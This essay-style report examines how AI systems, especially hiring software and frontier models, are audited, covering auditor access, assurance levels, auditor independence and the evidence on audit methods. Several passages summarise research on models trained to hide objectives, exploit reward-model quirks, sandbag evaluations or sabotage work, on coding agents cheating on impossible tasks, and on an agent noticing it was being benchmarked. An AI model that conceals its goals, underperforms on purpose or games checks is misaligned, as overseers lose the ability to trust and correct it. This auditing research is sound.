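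Companies may refuse auditors access because of commercial confidentiality, pressure to release products, or ignorance of the risks their own systems pose, according to the UK Government. Some also fear that sharing too much will weaken their security, especially when nobody has told them what an auditor needs. ISAE 3000 gives the auditor no right of access. The platform auditors had a legal right to data and premises under the EU's Digital Services Act, but an auditor of the scoring system would have to rely on a contract.

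*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AI developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. It proposes borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting part of the audit team read sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also proposes having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share. That could work, but the auditor would need to control or test the system, because a summary from a system the company supplied would be another statement by the company.

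### The AI Assurance Levels

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers how much an audit relied on the company's own statements. They apply to developers of "frontier" systems, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and reaches conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
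| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted in examining the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company that would matter to the findings | Not yet feasible |

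The higher levels have a wider scope because, the paper argues, tests of a single model are too narrow. A developer may use a dangerous model internally without releasing it, or release a safe model and store its files where thieves can copy them. The paper therefore recommends that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI.

The scheme and ISAE 3000 share the idea that readers should know how much confidence a conclusion deserves, but their levels measure different things.

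| | ISAE 3000 | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Limited and reasonable | AAL-1 to AAL-4 |
| What a higher level means | A lower risk that the conclusion is wrong | Deeper access, a wider scope and less trust in the company |
| Scope | Whatever subject the parties agree on, if it is suitable | Widens from one system to the whole organisation |
| Deception | The auditor stays sceptical, but may accept records as genuine unless there is reason for doubt | The highest level rules out significant deception |
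| Changes after the report | The opinion keeps its date | Findings lapse when their main assumptions no longer hold |

AAL-1 is therefore different from limited assurance. An auditor with query access alone might give reasonable assurance that version 3.1 scores CVs the same when only the applicant's name differs, because the claim is narrow and the auditor can produce the evidence directly. The same auditor could not give any useful assurance about whether the company had hidden unfavourable test results.

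A report could state both, which would help readers tell a demanding engagement from an easy one. An employer who read "Reasonable assurance, AAL-1" would learn that the evidence was strong for the stated claim, but that the auditor had relied on the company for much of the background. Somebody would have to adapt the levels first, because a vendor of hiring software does not need an audit designed for a developer of frontier models.

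AAL-4 may also be a distant goal for reasons that have little to do with AI. Financial auditors have had full access to ledgers and bank confirmations for more than a century, and they still miss frauds in which managers and outsiders collude.

### The trial in Gujarat

Most auditors depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit, because those companies choose and pay them. Ethical rules forbid auditors from owning shares in a client or reviewing work they did for it, but they allow the client to choose and pay the auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits.

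The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the other plants, the researchers made several changes at once:

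- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent engineers who measured the same pollutant found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest reductions came from plants with the highest emissions.

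Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure emissions, so training would not have solved the problem. The researchers changed the assignment, payment and checks together, so we cannot tell from the trial how much each contributed. Random assignment without repeated measurements might have achieved much less. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

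### Would the same reform work for AI?

The incentives look similar. X replaced FTI Consulting after a critical audit of its platform, and any auditor of the scoring system would know the company could hire someone more agreeable next year. The Gujarat reform also had a large enough effect that even a fraction of it would be valuable.

But an engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument and check a reading against a legal limit, and most AI audits have no such limit. An auditor who wanted to please the scoring company could do so without inventing figures, by accepting a lenient definition of fairness, testing only warehouse jobs or choosing an easy set of CVs. Anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same number. A reform for AI would therefore also have to take the choice of criteria away from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly addresses this by recommending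 that auditors define their own measures instead of validating the company's.

Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish plants. The plants most at risk of punishment probably had the strongest reason to clean up. If an honest auditor reports that a scoring system has an impact ratio of 0.60, the company may do nothing unless a law forbids that ratio or a customer objects.

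Few firms can examine a frontier model, whereas many in Gujarat could measure dust, so assigning one at random there did little to reduce the quality of audits. Some AI auditors may also want to sell the developer other services, so one that a regulator assigned this year could still hope for a consulting contract next year. The paper therefore also recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

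The Gujarat model would be easiest to try under New York City's hiring law, which already prescribes a calculation that many firms can do. The city could charge each vendor a fixed fee, draw the auditor by lot from an approved list, and recalculate a sample of the ratios from the original logs. This would catch careless and dishonest work, though it would not fix the poor measure or the lack of a minimum ratio. The city could also test the change as Duflo and colleagues tested their reform, by applying it to a random half of vendors first.

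American states are considering a different institution, the independent verification organisation, which Virginia told a legislative commission to study. In the usual version, the state approves private verifiers, and AI developers that pass a verifier's assessment get some legal protection. State approval could help with competence, because the state would check the verifiers' skills once instead of leaving every customer to do it. Independence depends on who selects the verifier. If developers can choose from the approved list, a lenient verifier will attract more business, and the legal protection gives developers more reason to choose one. The state could reduce this problem by assigning verifiers itself and repeating part of their work.

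### The White House accord

These questions became urgent for the largest AI developers on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Developers are to set up controls over their models, including some that stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team is then to check those controls, an outside party is to assess them independently, and a board committee is to oversee the whole process and receive the reports.

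An "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. This wording would allow one developer to hire an accounting firm and another to hire a small research laboratory. "As intended" refers to the developer's own intentions, so a developer that intended to review one in 1,000 of its agents' actions could get a clean report for doing exactly that, even if that was far too few to catch a break-in.

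Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different amounts of scrutiny. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of the assessors' quality. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit if developers had to hire firms like it. The criticism still holds, because the wording quoted above sets no qualifications.

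Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. They have no deadline for completing the audits.

ISAE 3000 expects an auditor to decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement, but under these deadlines the auditor may start work a month before the standards exist. If the auditor helped the developer write them in January, it would then be judging controls against standards it had helped to design. It would be safer to sign a contract in December that, if the January standards are too weak, lets the auditor withdraw or say so publicly.

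The board committee can demand changes and needs to see the unedited findings. ISAE 3000 allows a report meant only for a board that oversees the managers responsible for the controls. But if nobody outside the developer could read the report, customers and regulators would have to take the developer's word for what the auditor found. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and publishing a shortened one. For the public version to help outsiders, the auditor should write or approve it.

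Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no announced enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. Liability would give developers a stronger reason to want a thorough audit. Its effect on auditors is less certain, since fear of a dispute may have led some platform auditors to withhold conclusions. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

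The signatories could adopt Gujarat's approach without waiting for a law. They have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign the auditors, and have a second firm repeat some of the tests each year. With six companies and few qualified firms, auditors would soon be assigned to the same companies again, so the companies would also have to stop buying other services from them. That would be a sacrifice, because a frontier model's developer often most wants to hire the people who are best able to test it.

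## What evidence would show that AI assurance works?

Competent, independent auditors with full access can still miss faults because of the methods they use. It would help employers to know how well an audit method works before they rely on an auditor's opinion of the scoring system. Evidence could show that a method does any of four things, and each needs its own kind of study.

| What the method might do | Study | Measure |
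|---|---|---|
| Find faults that are there | Give auditors a mixture of faulty and sound systems | Share of faulty systems caught, and share of sound ones wrongly failed |
| Give the same answer in different hands | Have several auditors assess one system separately | How often their conclusions match, beyond what chance would produce |
| Predict failures in use | Follow systems after the audit | Failure rates of passed and failed systems |
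| Change what developers do | Audit a random half of a group of companies | Difference between the two halves' systems |

An assurance method can produce agreement between auditors, detect faults or lead to fixes without doing all three. Two auditors who read only a company's policies will probably agree with each other and both miss the same bias in its AI system. An audit can also find every fault and change nothing if the company ignores the report.

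The numbers that are easiest to collect about AI assurance measure none of the four. Market size shows only that people buy the service, perhaps because a law or a large customer requires it. The number of certificates issued is no better, since a certifier that passed everyone would issue more than a strict one. Client satisfaction may even be higher when the audit is worse, because the client is usually the company under audit, and a company with a biased system has little reason to complain about an auditor who missed the bias. Applicants the system rejected have a reason to complain, but they seldom know there was an audit.

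### Planting a fault and sending in the auditors

In a planted-defect study, researchers build a fault into a system and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers can then count how often the auditors miss it, which they could not do in an ordinary audit because nobody knows what the auditor missed.

In early 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a study of this kind, which they called an auditing game. When developers train a language model, a second model often scores its answers, and the language model learns to write whatever scores well. The researchers trained a model to exploit quirks in that scoring, for example by recommending bottled water far too often, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which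 could only exchange messages with it, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and broke its internal activity into recognisable concepts.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal. But the game used one model and only one team had restricted access, so the result could also reflect differences in the teams' skill, and it doesn't provide a general detection rate.

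Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human teams also cannot play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, brought out seven of ten behaviours planted in other models, although a person still had to review its many transcripts. Anthropic had used the Marks game both to develop and to test the first agent, so the 42% may be too high.

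In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test using 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, a helper model that wrote many varied passages for the tested model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Results also varied by behaviour. The chatting agent recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong in only 17.

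These figures are based on lenient scoring, because the agent made ten guesses per attempt and needed only one to be correct. An auditor who reported nine false faults alongside each real one would not be much help. Since every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, the benchmark also cannot show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

The Marks game also had no sound models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three among its five. The other two were sandbagging, which means performing worse on tests than they could. The auditors classified only one model correctly. They flagged all three sound models and one sandbagger, and passed the other sandbagger. With more access, they classified two correctly. The people who built the models were trying to fool the auditors, which made the test harder than most companies would set.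 Taylor and colleagues warn that the test is too small to yield detection rates.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models tested had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide it, which made the auditor's task easier. An automated tool called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and a researcher used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. Petri's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had also produced incriminating conversations with the other two, but its summary and average scores didn't reveal them among the thousands of others.

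Catching three out of three models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an audit that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

Researchers could run the same kind of study on hiring software. They might prepare 40 versions of the scoring system and plant a fault in 20 of them. One might have a hidden penalty for career breaks, another might have logs that omit an employer, and a third might have a letter-writing model that invents missing licences. Each audit firm would receive a random selection and give an opinion on the same claim. If the firms caught 14 of the 20 faulty versions, the detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. If they failed two of the 20 sound versions, the false-alarm rate would be 10%, with an interval from about 3% to 30%. Even with 40 versions, these estimates would be rough, but much better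 than having none.

### What a pass is worth

An employer who reads a clean opinion wants to know how likely the system is to be defective anyway. That depends on both error rates and on how common defects are. If *b* is the share of all systems that are defective, *d* the share of defective systems that the audit catches, and *f* the share of sound systems that it wrongly fails, then

> chance that a passed system is defective = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

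Suppose 10 of 100 scoring systems are defective, and an audit catches 70% of the defective systems but fails 10% of the sound ones. It passes 3 defective systems and 81 sound ones, so 3.6% of the 84 systems that pass are defective. The next table compares this audit with three alternatives.

| Audit | Defective systems caught | Sound systems failed | Passed systems that are defective | Failed systems that are defective |
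|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% | – |
| Thorough but imperfect | 70% | 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Cautious about accusing | 30% | 0% | 7.2% | 100% |
| Suspicious of everything | 70% | 70% | 10% | 10% |

Companies will like the cautious auditor because it never accuses a sound company, but an employer who relies on its clean opinions is little better off than one with no audit. The suspicious auditor could truthfully advertise that it catches 70% of defective systems, even though its opinions are worthless. A detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate.

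More than half of the companies that fail the thorough audit have done nothing wrong, and employers do not see this. Companies that fail should therefore get a second, more careful review before anyone publishes an adverse opinion. However, letting companies arrange that review themselves is dangerous. If every company that fails can hire another auditor of the same quality and show employers only the better result, the share of defective systems among those with a clean opinion rises from 3.6% to 5.4%, assuming the two auditors' errors are independent.

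Nobody knows the value of *b* for hiring software. If half of all systems were defective, a quarter of those that passed the thorough audit would be defective.

### From planted faults to natural ones

Detection rates from planted-defect studies may be too high to use directly in this formula. The bias in a real company's model usually comes from years of old hiring decisions, learned along with everything else, whereas researchers often add a planted behaviour in a short, separate round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerged gradually.

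In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the way a fault is planted affects how easily it can be detected. They used seven training methods to give small language models harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, then tried to detect it with four techniques that read a model's internal activity. Success still varied widely with the training method. A habit was often harder to detect when the researchers worked it into the developer's original training data, which is closer to how a natural fault arises, than when they added it afterwards. Detection rates from models with faults added afterwards may therefore be too high for natural faults, at least with these techniques.

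In the study closest to the scoring system, *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in a language model that answers medical questions. Some versions leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, some towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and some towards low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 versions. It recognised the racial bias most often and the age bias least often, and it did much better when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. The auditor had a large advantage over anyone examining a hiring tool, because it started with ten answers that showed the bias.

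Wang and colleagues also checked whether more realistic models were harder to audit, and found no simple pattern. Versions with the racial bias revealed more when they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while versions with the gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. So no single correction will convert a score on planted defects into a rate for natural faults. The correction could even have to raise the score, because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a fault deliberately trained into a model to escape detection may be harder to find than one that arose by accident.

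Auditors in these studies also know, or can guess, that there is something to find. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), a study of AI agents that look for software defects, reports an extreme example. In 15 of 18 audits by one model, the agent's reasoning stated that it was taking part in a benchmark. It speculated about planted defects or treated the project's public list of problems as the answer key. Human auditors would look harder too if they knew that half of the systems were faulty. The best remedy would be for a cooperating vendor to hire the audit firm in the usual way and submit a version with a planted fault, without telling the auditors about it.

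Researchers could also study natural faults, but they would then have no complete list of faults to check the results against. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an auditing tool on 12 errors that a benchmark's creators had confirmed, and notes that other errors may remain undiscovered. A tool that found all 12 might therefore still have missed another 12.

Auditors can estimate how many faults they have missed with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults in a system and a second, working separately, finds 15, ten of which the first also found. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, which suggests that the second finds about half of all faults. Those 15 faults would then be half of a total of about 30. The two auditors found 25 between them, so about five would remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both auditors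 tend to miss the same difficult faults, so it works best when their methods differ.

For now, planted-defect studies are most useful for comparing methods on the same models and for exposing audits that miss even obvious faults. A firm that catches 70% of planted biases has shown some skill, but an employer should not assume that the firm catches 70% of real ones.

### How often auditors agree

In the EU platform audits, audit firms tested the same legal duty in different ways. But most of them examined different platforms, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the auditor. A study that measures agreement between auditors would need to give several of them the same system.

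In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested the same version of Meta's Llama model, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, more than five points below at least one of the others. The teams compared their code and found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After they corrected this, all three scores were between 94.8% and 96.4%. On a reading test, the scores were 73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%, mainly because the institutes had given the model different instructions. If Meta had claimed a score of at least 80%, one institute would have confirmed the claim and two would have rejected it.

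These were expert teams that met every week and used public tests with known answers. Auditors working separately on a vaguer claim would probably agree less.

Public test results seldom allow such a comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some had used different test conditions on purpose, so the 51.9% figure overstates how often competent testers would disagree about the same test.

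Automated audits can give the same agent very different scores depending on the background material the auditing model receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist et al., 2026) used Petri to measure how readily coding agents cheat when a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, one agent's average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model received records of that agent's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of the effect remained when the auditing model saw only a summary of the benchmark, so the summary had probably suggested better ways to provoke cheating. Showing the auditing model some real software lowered scores, in one case from 4.8 to 1.3. An audit firm that changed its background material between two clients could therefore give them very different reports for the same behaviour.

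Human assessors disagree as well. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60.0% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. They differed mainly when a document described a control but they could find no separate proof that it existed. Agreement within one level is reassuring for a rating, but much less so for an assurance opinion, because one level may separate a pass from a fail. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts rated 75 add-on skills for medical research agents and came within one rank of each other 74.7% of the time.

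Simple percentages also exaggerate agreement when most systems pass. Two auditors who each passed 90% of systems at random would agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two auditors agreed on 86% of systems and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be only 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. For the security controls, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.58, usually considered moderate agreement.

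Disagreement is not always a bad sign. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which AI reviewers looked for errors planted in astrophysics papers. Reviewers with similar detection rates often caught different errors. The software study found similar variation when one model ran an audit three times with the same instructions and turned up 15, 19 and 28 defects that nobody had made public. If two auditors each catch half of the faults and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. An employer may therefore want to pay for a second auditor when auditors find different faults. If they disagree about whether the same impact ratio is fair, a second auditor will only add another opinion, and the remedy is a clearer criterion.

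A feasible study could measure how much a clearer criterion helps auditors agree. Researchers would give eight audit firms a frozen copy of the scoring system and its logs. Four firms would assess the claim that the system is fair, and the other four would assess the more specific claim that every impact ratio was at least 0.80. If only the firms in the second group agreed with each other, the disagreement in the first would be mostly due to the criteria, but if the second group disagreed too, the auditors' methods would be the cause. The study would need to include several systems, because the firms' opinions on a single system could match by luck.

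### Whether a clean opinion predicts anything

An audit can correctly find a fault that never matters in use, or miss one that looks harmless but does matter. Employers care most about whether systems with clean audit opinions cause less trouble afterwards. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for how models misbehave in the real world. A similar gap has appeared in medicine, where the first version of the Epic sepsis model performed much worse at a Michigan hospital than its developer's figures had suggested.

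To test whether audit opinions predict later problems, researchers would record every opinion on the day the auditor gives it, follow the systems for a year, and count incidents such as upheld discrimination complaints or emergency withdrawals. If 4% of passed systems and 12% of failed ones had an incident, the researchers would need about 180 systems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That many failed systems would probably be hard to find, because companies often fix or withdraw a product before the auditor can give an adverse opinion.

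If a company fixes the fault its auditor found, the system that failed the audit may do as well as those that passed, and the audit will seem to have predicted nothing even though it prevented the harm. Researchers would therefore need to record which version the auditor examined and what the company changed. They would also need to search equally hard for incidents in both groups, because a company that has just been audited may keep better records and so report more problems.

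Researchers who study financial audits face similar difficulties. They measure audit quality partly by counting restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that an auditor had approved. A restatement is good evidence that the audit missed something, but errors that nobody discovers are never counted. Bias in a hiring tool is even easier to overlook, because each applicant sees only their own result.

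A cheaper study could use ordinary audit results instead of incidents. Researchers could check whether a hiring tool's impact ratio in one of New York City's yearly bias audits predicts its ratio in the next, and whether the prediction fails after a major update. If last year's ratio barely predicted this year's, employers would have little reason to choose a tool based on its audit.

### Whether developers change

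Showing that audits change behaviour requires a comparison with what companies would have done anyway. Positive conclusions became more common in the second round of the EU's platform audits, but every large platform had an audit, so there was no unaudited group to compare them with.

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones has a different weakness. A company that already tests its systems carefully will find ISO/IEC 42001 certification cheaper and is more likely to apply for it. Certified companies might therefore have better systems than average even if certification changed nothing.

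The Gujarat trial avoided both problems by applying its new audit rules to plants chosen at random. It compared two kinds of audit, but an AI study could also test whether any audit is better than none. Suppose 200 vendors of hiring software agreed to take part. Researchers would audit 100 of them, chosen at random, this year and the rest next year, and would collect logs from all 200 at the end of the first year. Any difference between the two groups larger than chance could explain would be the effect of the audits. Because no vendor would wait long for an audit, recruiting vendors should be easier.

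The researchers should also measure something the auditors did not. A vendor that knows the audit covers impact ratios can raise the scores of a few women just below the cut-off and change nothing else. The ratio would improve, but the system might still send false reasons for its decisions or rank experienced women too low. If the audited vendors did better only on the audited measure, they would have learned only how to pass the audit.

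Audit firms have little incentive to pay for such studies, which might embarrass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund analysis of audit quality and publish the results. Insurers may have the strongest motive, because they lose money when a system with a clean opinion causes harm. An insurer that covers both audited and unaudited hiring tools could start by comparing the claims against each group, though it would have to allow for differences between companies that choose an audit and those that do not. Its records would also omit applicants who never made a claim because they never learned why they were rejected.
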